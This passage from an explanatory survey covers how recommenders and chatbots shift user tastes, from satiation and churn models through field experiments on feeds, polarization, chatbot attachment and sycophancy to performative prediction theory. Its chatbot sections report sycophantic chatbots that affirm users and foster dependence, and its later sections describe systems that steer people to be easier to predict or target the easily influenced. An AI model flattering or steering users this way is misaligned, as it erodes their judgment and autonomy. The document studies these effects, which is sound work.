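next s = ρ(s + 1) if the system has just played the item, and ρs if it has not

The number λ sets how much satiation reduces enjoyment, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much satiation carries over to the next step. (Leqi and colleagues also allow random noise.) With b = 1 and λ = ρ = 0.5, four plays in a row give rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. After three steps without the song, the next play gives 0.94.

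Variety increases reward under this rule even if the listener likes every song equally. Playing one song on repeat eventually yields a reward of 0.5 per play, while alternating two such songs yields about 0.83. Leqi and colleagues prove that if all songs have the same b, λ and ρ, the greedy policy, which always plays the song with the highest immediate reward, is optimal and cycles through the songs in turn.

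The greedy policy can fail when items differ. Suppose a favourite song has a base reward of 1.75 and a filler song 1, with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5 for both. Over three steps, a greedy system plays the favourite twice, earning 1.75 and 1.25. Either song would then earn 1, so the total is 4. Playing favourite, filler, favourite earns 1.75, 1 and 1.5, a total of 4.25. The greedy system maximizes only the next reward, so it repeats the favourite before its reward can recover.

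In practice, the system does not know the satiation levels or how fast they fade. Leqi and colleagues' algorithm plays each item repeatedly to estimate both, then plans several steps ahead. Satiation is an easier problem than lasting change in taste because it fades.

Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, model both boredom and growing familiarity. The reward from each advertisement has a positive part that depends on how many the person has already seen, and each earlier advertisement subtracts a penalty that fades with time. The best schedule spreads the advertisements almost evenly if the penalty fades quickly, but bunches them at the beginning and end of the period if it fades slowly, because that gives the largest total distance between pairs. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, that unfamiliar items are also tiring.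 It argues that each user has a limit beyond which more novelty stops helping, and that averages can hide this because they stay steady after some users have passed their limit.

### Users who leave

Dissatisfied users may leave. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, assume that each user belongs to a hidden type with fixed tastes. The probability that a user clicks on a recommendation depends on the user's type and the recommendation's category. A user who clicks stays, while one who doesn't click leaves permanently with some probability. The policy therefore affects how long the interaction lasts as well as the total reward.

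This increases the effect of small differences in satisfaction on total clicks. If users leave at the first refusal, someone who clicks with probability 0.5 gives one click on average before leaving, and someone who clicks with probability 0.4 gives 0.67. The first user's click rate is 25 per cent higher, but their average total is 50 per cent higher.

Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with two types of user, all of whom leave at the first refusal.

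| | Type X (40% of users) | Type Y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clicking on category 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Chance of clicking on category 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Category 2 is the better category to show first because 39.4 per cent of new users click on it, compared with 36.8 per cent for category 1. However, the best policy switches to category 1 at around the seventh article. Type X users are slightly more likely to stay through a run of category 2, so their share of the remaining users grows, and they stay longer if the system then shows them category 1. Switching gains only roughly a hundred-thousandth of a click per user over never switching, but the example shows that no single category is best throughout, even though nobody's taste changes. It also produces covariate shift within a single session, because the mix of users who reach the tenth article differs from the mix who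 saw the first.

When the system has to learn the probabilities, every experiment risks losing a user. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an algorithm for two types and two categories whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of users. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies services that know only how satisfied each type of user tends to be, not which type a new user is. It shows that the best policy stops exploring after finitely many recommendations. According to *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025), their planning algorithm works better with many types of user, but less well when items far outnumber types.

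Users may visit less often instead of leaving entirely. *Stay or Stray* (2026) keeps tastes fixed but lets the rates at which mainstream and niche users visit change along with the recommender's parameters. If niche users get poor recommendations and visit less often, the system has less data for learning how to serve them.

### Three effects from psychology

Curmei and colleagues argue that modellers should start from effects that psychologists have documented, write each as an equation, and check in simulation whether the predictions are plausible. They do this for three effects, where p is again a person's taste and v is the item shown, but p no longer has a fixed length:

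- *Mere exposure*: people come to like what they encounter often. The taste moves a fixed fraction η of the way towards the item, p + η(v − p), whether or not the person liked it.
- *Operant conditioning*: people return to what turned out better than expected and avoid what turned out worse. After a good surprise the taste moves towards v, and after a bad one towards −v, by a fraction that grows with the size of the surprise.
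- *Hedonic adaptation*: people return to a baseline. The taste moves a fraction η of the way towards a fixed point p*, whatever the system shows.

In the second equation, the surprise depends on the difference between the current rating and an average of past ratings, weighted toward recent ones. A rating of 0.8 is a good surprise to someone used to 0.5 and a bad one to someone used to 0.9. This resembles the trainer's fading praise, except that here the comparison changes the person's taste itself.

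In simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew mere-exposure users to one item and kept them there. Under operant conditioning, the same recommender produced cycles. The user liked an item, the system kept recommending it, and the user's expectations rose until the item could no longer exceed them. After a slight disappointment, the user gradually became bored and stayed bored until expectations had fallen far enough for another item to be satisfying. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and suggest that a flaw in their equation may be the cause. They did not test any of the three models against data from a real recommender.

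A simulation by Curmei and colleagues shows how changes in taste can mislead evaluators. Engineers often want a recommender to achieve both high ratings and varied content. The simulated recommender offers only items in the direction in which the user's taste has just moved, so it keeps shifting that taste. It performs worse than a standard method for users with fixed tastes, but for mere-exposure users it achieves both higher ratings and more variety. It does this by deliberately changing what they like.

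### Generative models and tastes that change each other

A recommender selects from a catalogue that already exists, whereas a generative model can also change what there is to choose from. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a platform whose users pick their favourites from a model's outputs. The platform trains the next version on those picks, and users' tastes then move towards what the new version produces. Each round has two updates:

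new share of item x = old share of x × how strongly users select x  
new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the new outputs

In the first equation, the selection factor grows exponentially with the match between the item and the user's taste. The second equation applies the mere-exposure effect to the model's average output, with β as the step size.

In one example, a model draws aeroplanes and cats equally often, and users slightly prefer aeroplanes, by 0.55 to 0.45. Users choose from a very large number of candidates, with β = 0.1 and the sharpness of choice set to 5, the value in Wei and colleagues' main experiments. Over four rounds, the share of aeroplanes rises from 50 to 62, 75, 86 and 95 per cent, and users' preference for them rises from 0.55 to 0.64. If tastes stayed fixed, the share would still reach 88 per cent, so most of the narrowing comes from selection.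 Changing tastes also make it possible for the model to settle on any item. For example, once it produces only cats and users have come to prefer them, their feedback doesn't push it to change.

Wei and colleagues ran the loop with real image generators and simulated users. When the users initially preferred only aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. Mixing in 90 per cent real photographs at every round kept the ten classes of image close to equal in both cases. Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data always leads to the same final state, but with the sharpness set to 5, the proof covers only mixtures in which less than about one part in ten billion is synthetic. The evidence for the 90 per cent mixture therefore comes only from the simulation.

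### Opposite predictions about repetition

These families disagree about what happens when a system shows the same thing again and again.

| Model | Something liked at first | Something disliked at first | After a long break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation (Dean and Morgenstern) | Liked more | Disliked more | The change remains |
| Mere exposure (Curmei and colleagues) | Pulled towards the item | Disliked less, then liked | The change remains unless other items undo it |
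| Satiation (Leqi and colleagues) | Enjoyed less | Enjoyed less | Enjoyment recovers |
| Operant conditioning (Curmei and colleagues) | Liked more, then less, in cycles | Depends on expectations | Depends on expectations |
| Hedonic adaptation (Curmei and colleagues) | Returns to baseline | Returns to baseline | At baseline |

The models' predictions differ most for things people dislike. Suppose a listener rates a style of music at −0.6 and the service plays it five times, with a step size of 0.1. Under mere exposure the rating rises to 0.06, so the listener has just begun to like the style. Under biased assimilation it falls to −0.77. A service that assumed mere exposure would keep playing the style to win the listener over, but if biased assimilation were the correct model, each play would deepen the dislike.

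Repeated exposure to something a person likes can increase their attachment to it or bore them. Under a model of biased assimilation, the best policy is to repeat one liked song forever, while under a satiation model it is to rotate songs. Both effects can operate in the same person at different speeds, as in Darmasubramanian and colleagues' model of advertising, where familiarity adds to the reward and recent exposure subtracts from it. A short trial may then detect the boredom but miss a slower change in taste.

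## Measured changes in real people

Models of taste make conflicting predictions about how recommendations affect people, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect. These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Behaviour on the platform is what people click, watch or share, and how long they stay. Ratings are the scores they give to an item or an answer. Attitudes are the opinions and wishes they still have after closing the app, such as an opinion about a war or a wish to confide in a friend.

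People's behaviour can change without their tastes changing. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment that randomised recommendations film by film. The recommendations affected what people watched, and much of their influence came from the information they gave about the films. Someone may watch a western because a recommendation led them to believe it was good, without becoming any fonder of westerns.

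### Ratings that move within minutes

Cosley and colleagues reported in 2003 that showing people a predicted rating pulls their own rating towards it, and Adomavicius and co-authors showed the same effect in 2013. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) recounts both results and adds that people rate the same item differently at different times, so they may have no settled opinion for the display to change.

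Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars, but the service displays a prediction of 4, and seeing it moves the viewer's rating a fifth of the way toward the prediction. The viewer enters 3.2, so the service records an error of 0.8 instead of 1 and then learns from a rating that partly reflects its own prediction. The display may have changed the rating without changing how much the viewer enjoyed the film.

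Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested whether ratings stay fixed, as standard bandit algorithms assume. They paid crowdworkers to read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each from 1 to 9. One group of 40 people cycled through the five series. Another group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if their tastes were fixed, each series should have received about the same average rating in both groups.

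After less than 30 minutes, the cycling group scored the liberal political series 0.57 points higher, the conservative political series 0.45 higher and the family series 0.29 higher. The differences for the other two series, 0.13 and 0.05, were too small to distinguish from chance.

The reported margin of error (0.27 points either way for the largest difference) probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Leqi and colleagues calculated it by resampling the scores separately at each step of the sequence, which ignores that some people score everything highly. A few generous readers in one group could therefore account for much of the difference. Such readers could also explain the odd finding that daily comic readers scored all five series 0.4 to 0.7 points higher when they read them in blocks, while less frequent readers scored all five 0.6 to 1.5 points higher when cycling through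 them. Each of these subgroups had only 16 to 23 people.

Even if the differences are real, they could come from boredom, tiredness late in the session, or contrast with the previous comic. A half-hour session cannot show whether anyone's taste in comics changed for longer than that.

### Feeds and political attitudes

Four large experiments measured both behaviour on a platform and political attitudes:

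- Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site resembling YouTube and varied the political slant of its recommendations.
- Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down or up in people's feeds on X.
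- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid X users to stay on either the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological one.
- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings, most of them designed to reduce hostility, on Facebook, Reddit and X.

The results use two units. On a *feeling thermometer*, people rate how warmly they feel towards a political party or its supporters, from 0 to 100 degrees. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores vary. An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th, and one of 0.027 SD would move them to about the 51st.

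| Experiment | People | Length of treatment | Behaviour on the platform | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 in four experiments | One session | Different videos watched, different viewing time | Little change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | No significant change | Other party: 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more |
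| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Engagement up 0.14 SD | Views on policy and news 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Engagement down 0.06 SD (not significant) | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 | Polarization down 0.027 SD |

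In the YouTube experiments, slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), covers three of the experiments. Participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. A slanted algorithm offered mostly videos that agreed with the last one, and a balanced algorithm offered both sides equally.

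The effect may be small because the exposure was short. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. The choice of outcome may also matter, since many Americans have held a view on gun control for years.

Statistical power is a further limit. Researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. An effect of 0.12 SD requires about 1,100 people per group, and an effect of 0.027 SD about 22,000. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers lowers these numbers. Nearly 9,000 people spread over four experiments gives at best about 1,100 per group, so the experiments could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues report.

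Piccardi and colleagues found a change in attitudes after only a week, perhaps because they targeted hostile posts. Their extension cut exposure to such posts by 91 per cent. People who saw fewer of them reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while using the feed, but the effect on emotions had disappeared by the follow-up survey. The change in warmth towards the other party remained, although its margin of error was wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly, so a change in attitudes may not show up in the usual engagement measures.

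Six months of treatment did not produce a visibly larger effect. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. This is weak evidence against the effect building up over time, because the treatments differed and the extension could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

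The new rankings also made participants' reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. One ranking that added news from a range of sources reduced polarization by 0.044 SD but worsened reported experiences by 0.068 SD. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The treatment was long enough for many attitudes to change, so short duration is a less convincing explanation for these null results than for those in the YouTube experiments. The experiment could still have missed effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

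### An effect that switching off does not undo

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to testing a real platform's policy, because they left X's algorithm unchanged. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Users who switched the other way did not become less conservative.

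Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people followed as the reason for this asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. If those users had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of its posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than if they had never used the algorithm. Going back to the chronological feed therefore does not restore the original conditions, because that feed is built from the user's own follows. Low statistical power does not explain the asymmetry, because about three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison.

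Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed over X's default react differently to political posts. About a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed before the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

If the accounts people followed do explain the result, a common test is misleading. A company might turn off its recommender for a random group of existing users and find no change in their opinions. The recommender could still have changed those opinions earlier, because the test measures only the influence that disappears while it runs. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had this design and found no political effects.

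Neither switch detectably changed party allegiance or hostility between parties. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that political identity may need much longer than a few weeks to shift. That is plausible for allegiance but less convincing for hostility, which Piccardi and colleagues changed in seven days. For hostility, the difference in what people saw is a likelier reason.

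### Chatbots: liking less and wanting more

With chatbots, ratings and attachment can move in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They added or subtracted a fixed pattern in the language model's internal activity to vary how strongly the chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. At one extreme it was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself.

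After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never rated the warm versions significantly more helpful.

Users' attachment grew even though their ratings fell. Over the month, users of the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end their wish for future AI companionship was about 6 points stronger. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on that wish a month later. A developer who collects ratings after single conversations would therefore overestimate how engaging people will find a warm chatbot later, and would miss their growing attachment.

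Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as liking the chatbot less over time while becoming sadder to leave it. Some people would fit this pattern through random variation in their answers, so comparing warm and cold versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. The cold version was deliberately cold, so this comparison does not measure the effect of a warm version relative to an ordinary chatbot.

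Users of the warm versions also moved 5 points towards believing that AI is actually conscious. But after a month, their emotional health did not differ measurably from that of users of the cold versions, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD either way. The trial therefore rules out all but very small average effects over a month, but not effects that take longer or occur only in vulnerable people.

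### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot is *sycophantic* if it affirms what users think whether or not they are right. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot were asked to discuss personal problems with it in 12 sessions.

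People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions was also lower, at 5.51 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. Both effects are about 0.2 SD. Neither the time people spent with others nor their intellectual humility changed measurably.

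The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and lasted through the three weeks, so it may have been a quick adjustment rather than a gradual one. The effects may be larger than in everyday use, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured both ratings and judgements about a personal conflict. People rated the quality of the sycophantic model's answers 0.38 points higher and were 0.51 points more inclined to use it again. The same replies also made them 1.08 points surer that they were in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship.

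Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who chatted longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the trial did not randomise how long people chatted. They chose that themselves, and loneliness may have led them to chat more.

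Fang and colleagues also reported in March 2025 that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who chatted for the same time. This comparison is shaky because voice users typically chatted for longer. At six minutes a day, for example, it compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of chatbot use itself.

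### From weeks of exposure to months of optimisation

A measurement after several weeks is compatible with very different outcomes after six months. Gauthier and colleagues found a 0.12 SD shift after seven weeks. If every week adds the same amount and nothing fades, the shift reaches about 0.45 SD after 26 weeks. If a fifth of the accumulated effect also fades each week, the shift levels off at about 0.15 SD. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires repeated measurements over a long period, preferably including some after the treatment has stopped.

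In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the system would do, and it did not adjust to what had changed each participant's mind. A longer trial of the same kind would have the same limitation. A policy that optimises over months can learn who is easily influenced and by what. An average shift of 0.12 SD could mean that everyone moved by 0.12 SD, or that a tenth of people moved by 1.2 SD and the rest not at all. In the second case, a system rewarded for the change could concentrate on that tenth. X's algorithm does respond to its users, but an experiment that switches it on or off cannot separate the effect of any long-run planning from the effect of showing popular posts.

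Nearly everyone in the comparison groups had also used recommenders before, so trials of new rankings measure the difference between two policies for people whom earlier policies had influenced. The trials also change the feeds of only a few thousand people while the rest of the platform stays the same. Stray and colleagues expect that if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, journalists, politicians and other creators would start to write for the new ranking, which no experiment on individual users can capture.

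Platforms hold years of records, but without random assignment it is hard to tell the system's influence on a person from changes that would have happened anyway. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two learning systems that differ only in their horizon, with one rewarded for the next click and the other for clicks over several months. It would survey both groups outside the platform for a year or more.

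## What repeated retraining converges to

Most experiments on people keep the recommender's policy fixed, but commercial systems keep learning. Each new version learns from people the previous version influenced, and then influences them itself. This loop may settle on a policy that further retraining doesn't change. That policy isn't necessarily the best one available, and it can depend on where the loop started.

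### An example with two items

Suppose a service shows a person one of two items at each visit. The person clicks item B with probability 0.5, whatever the service does. They click item A with probability 0.3 + 0.6p, where p is the share of visits when the service shows A. So the more they see A, the more they like it, as in the mere-exposure effect. Every month, the service measures both click rates and then shows only the item with the higher rate.

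If the service starts by showing A 20 per cent of the time, the person clicks A with probability 0.42. B's click rate is 0.5, so the service drops A and p falls to 0. The person would now click A with a probability of only 0.3, so retraining does not bring it back. If the service starts at 50 per cent, A's click rate is 0.6, so the service switches to showing only A, and A's click rate climbs to 0.9. At p = 1/3, both items earn 0.5. From any lower start, retraining ends at p = 0 with an average reward of 0.5, and from any higher start it ends at p = 1 with an average reward of 0.9.

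Both end points are *performatively stable*, because each policy is the best reply to the person it has produced. The dividing line is also stable by this definition, since the items tie there, but the slightest change in p sends the service to one of the ends. Only p = 1 is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it earns the highest reward once we count the person's response. The service earns that reward by making the person like A, since someone who has seen only one of the items prefers that item. Being optimal in this sense does not mean that the change is good for the person.

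A cautious trial would miss the optimum. The average reward is

p(0.3 + 0.6p) + (1 − p)0.5 = 0.5 − 0.2p + 0.6p².

If a service that shows only B starts showing A a tenth of the time, its average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.486. The average rises above 0.5 only when the service shows A more than a third of the time.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The theory of such loops began with economic forecasting. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954 whether a published forecast can still come true when people react to it. They and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, found that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, there is always at least one forecast that would come true if published.

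Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. Their central device is the *distribution map*, D. If θ stands for a model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) is the distribution of the data that people produce once that model is in use. Retraining then means collecting data from D(θ), finding the model with the lowest expected loss on those data, deploying it, and repeating. (The loss measures how wrong the predictions are.) Whether this converges depends on three numbers:

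- the *sensitivity* ε, which limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters move by one unit;
- the *smoothness* β, which limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data shift by one unit;
- the *strong convexity* μ, the minimum curvature of the loss, which is large if the loss is a steep bowl with a well-defined bottom.

Moving the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. In a bowl with curvature μ, that moves the bottom by at most εβ/μ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/μ, and retraining converges to a single stable model if this is less than 1, or equivalently if

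ε < μ/β.

In the earlier example of a 3-star film, seeing a prediction moves viewers' ratings a fifth of the way towards it. The model is a single number, the displayed prediction. With squared error as the loss, μ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1, and here it is 0.2. Retraining lowers the prediction from 4 stars to 3.2, then 3.04, then 3.008, so the loop removes the initial error. If each extra star displayed raised ratings by 1.2 stars instead, a first prediction of 3.1 would become 3.12, then 3.14, and keep climbing to the top of the scale.

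### Accurate predictions and predictable people

A stable model can still have a higher loss than another model would. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which we adapt here to two groups of users. Suppose 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would click on a video if the model didn't influence them. The model predicts a click rate of 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second. Its predictions raise the first group's actual rate by 0.2θ and lower the second's by the same amount.

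The stable model has θ = 0.25. It predicts that 75 per cent of the first group will click, and 75 per cent do. Its average squared error is 0.1875, all of it due to the randomness of individual clicks. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts that 83 per cent of the first group will click, but only 77 per cent do. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.1833, because its exaggerated predictions make the users' behaviour less random.

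Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error *learning*, which is predicting people well as they are, and *steering*, which is moving them to where they are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/μ of each other, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. So if people react only weakly, steering gains little and a stable model is nearly optimal.

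Stability is much easier to check than optimality. An engineer can collect data under the current model, retrain, and see whether the model changes. Checking optimality means comparing the model with every other model on the data that each would produce, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, since the data a stable model produces gives no reason to change it. In the two-item example, if the service that shows only B tested A on a few visits, it would correctly find that this person prefers B.

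### When no single model is stable

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. The two-item example lacks strong convexity because, for given click rates, the reward is linear in p. The best value of p is therefore nearly always one extreme or the other.

If outcomes change abruptly with the model's prediction, there may be no stable model for retraining to reach. Suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is 50 per cent or less, and that in one group of students everyone graduates with help and nobody does without it. If the model predicts that these students won't graduate, they get help and graduate. After retraining, the model predicts that they will graduate, so the school withdraws the help and they don't. The predicted chance alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The example is extreme, but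 *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that the chance of graduating does jump at such a cut-off.

When people react strongly to a model, a stable model can be hard to find even if their reactions are smooth. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even when εβ/μ is only slightly above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm.

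One way to make retraining converge for a broader class of problems is to reuse old data, as *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves. Suppose people overreact against a prediction, so that an error of 1 produces data that are off by 1.2 in the other direction. Retraining on the latest data alone makes the error grow every round, but using equal parts of the latest and the previous data makes it shrink toward zero, because the two overreactions partly cancel.

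The other way is to choose at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that a learner reaches such a mixture, however people react, if its average regret (ordinary regret, not policy regret) shrinks to zero. The school could alternate between predicting 50 and 51 per cent. Half the students would get help and graduate, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on the combined records. The result is very general, but stability is a weak guarantee, since half of these students still fail.

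Reaching a stable mixture also takes many deployments, and people react to each new version. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to roughly d log(1/δ) for a model with d parameters and a tolerance of δ. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case if δ is small. They suggest that a large platform might deploy a few dozen new models a year, so even a model with a thousand parameters could take decades to stabilize.

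### Policies that change rewards and transitions

A prediction model makes one prediction per case, whereas a policy takes a series of actions that lead people from one state to another. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to this case. Each policy π produces its own MDP, with its own rewards and transition probabilities. Write V(π, π′) for the return that policy π would earn in the environment that policy π′ has produced. Then

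- π is stable if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every policy π′;
- π is optimal if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every policy π′.

To determine whether π is stable, we test every alternative on people whom π has shaped, whereas to determine whether it is optimal, we test each alternative on the people that alternative would shape.

The two-item example is a problem of this kind with a single state. Its optimal policy was also stable, but Mandal and colleagues give an example where the optimal policy is not. Action a gives a reward of 0.5 − εθ and action b gives 0.5 + εθ, where θ is the share of the time that the policy chooses a. For instance, b could be a favourite song that a listener enjoys more if the service sometimes plays something else. With ε = 0.2, always choosing b gives 0.5 and is stable. The optimal policy chooses b three quarters of the time and gives 0.525 on average. But under that policy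 b gives 0.55 and a only 0.45, so retraining produces a policy that always chooses b, and the average falls back to 0.5.

To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues change the objective. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list d(s, a) of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is then the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a). They subtract from the return a penalty of (λ/2) × the sum of the squares of d(s, a), which is smallest if the policy spreads its choices evenly. The penalty gives the objective a rounded peak, which serves the same purpose as strong convexity.

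In the two-item example with a horizon of one step, the penalty turns the monthly jump into a gradual move:

next p = 0.5 + (0.6p − 0.2)/(2λ).

With λ = 1, a service that starts at p = 0 moves to 0.4, 0.52 and 0.56, and one that starts at p = 1 moves to 0.7, 0.61 and 0.58. Both converge to 0.57, so the starting point no longer matters, but the average reward is 0.58, well short of 0.9.

The general theorem assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change by at most ε_r and ε_p per unit of change in the occupancy measure. Retraining then converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

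λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and γ the discount factor. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the two-item example, any λ above 0.3 is enough, whereas the formula asks for about 10, which forces the service to show the items almost equally often. The formula also grows with the fourth power of the horizon. For γ = 0.9 and the same sensitivities, it asks for a penalty 10,000 times as large as for a one-step horizon, and such a penalty would swamp the reward. So the theorem shows that retraining can be made to converge, but it says little about the lightly penalised systems that companies would want to run.

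The number of states is also a problem. If a music service's state is the last ten tracks from a catalogue of 1,000, there are 10³⁰ states. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, replace the list of states with D features, such as tempo or genre, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Their conditions depend on D instead of S. But they also cap how strongly transitions may respond to the policy, and a larger penalty doesn't lift that cap, so the theorem doesn't apply if what people do next depends heavily on what the service has shown them.

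Random mixtures help less in reinforcement learning than they do in prediction. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of stable mixture. Both compare the mixture with alternative policies in the environments the mixture has produced. *Local* stability gives weight only to the states that the mixture visits, while *global* stability counts the states that the alternative would visit. Mandal proves that a learner can always reach local stability, even if the environment reacts abruptly. But in one example, a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. Similarly, a music recommender could be locally stable even if a policy that gradually introduced people to difficult music would do better given their present tastes, because the recommender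 never leads anyone far enough into that music to reach the states where the other policy does better.

### People who adjust gradually

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, whatever happened in between. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the population's response depend on its current state as well as on the model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) does the same for reinforcement learning, where each round's MDP depends on the policy and on the previous round's MDP.

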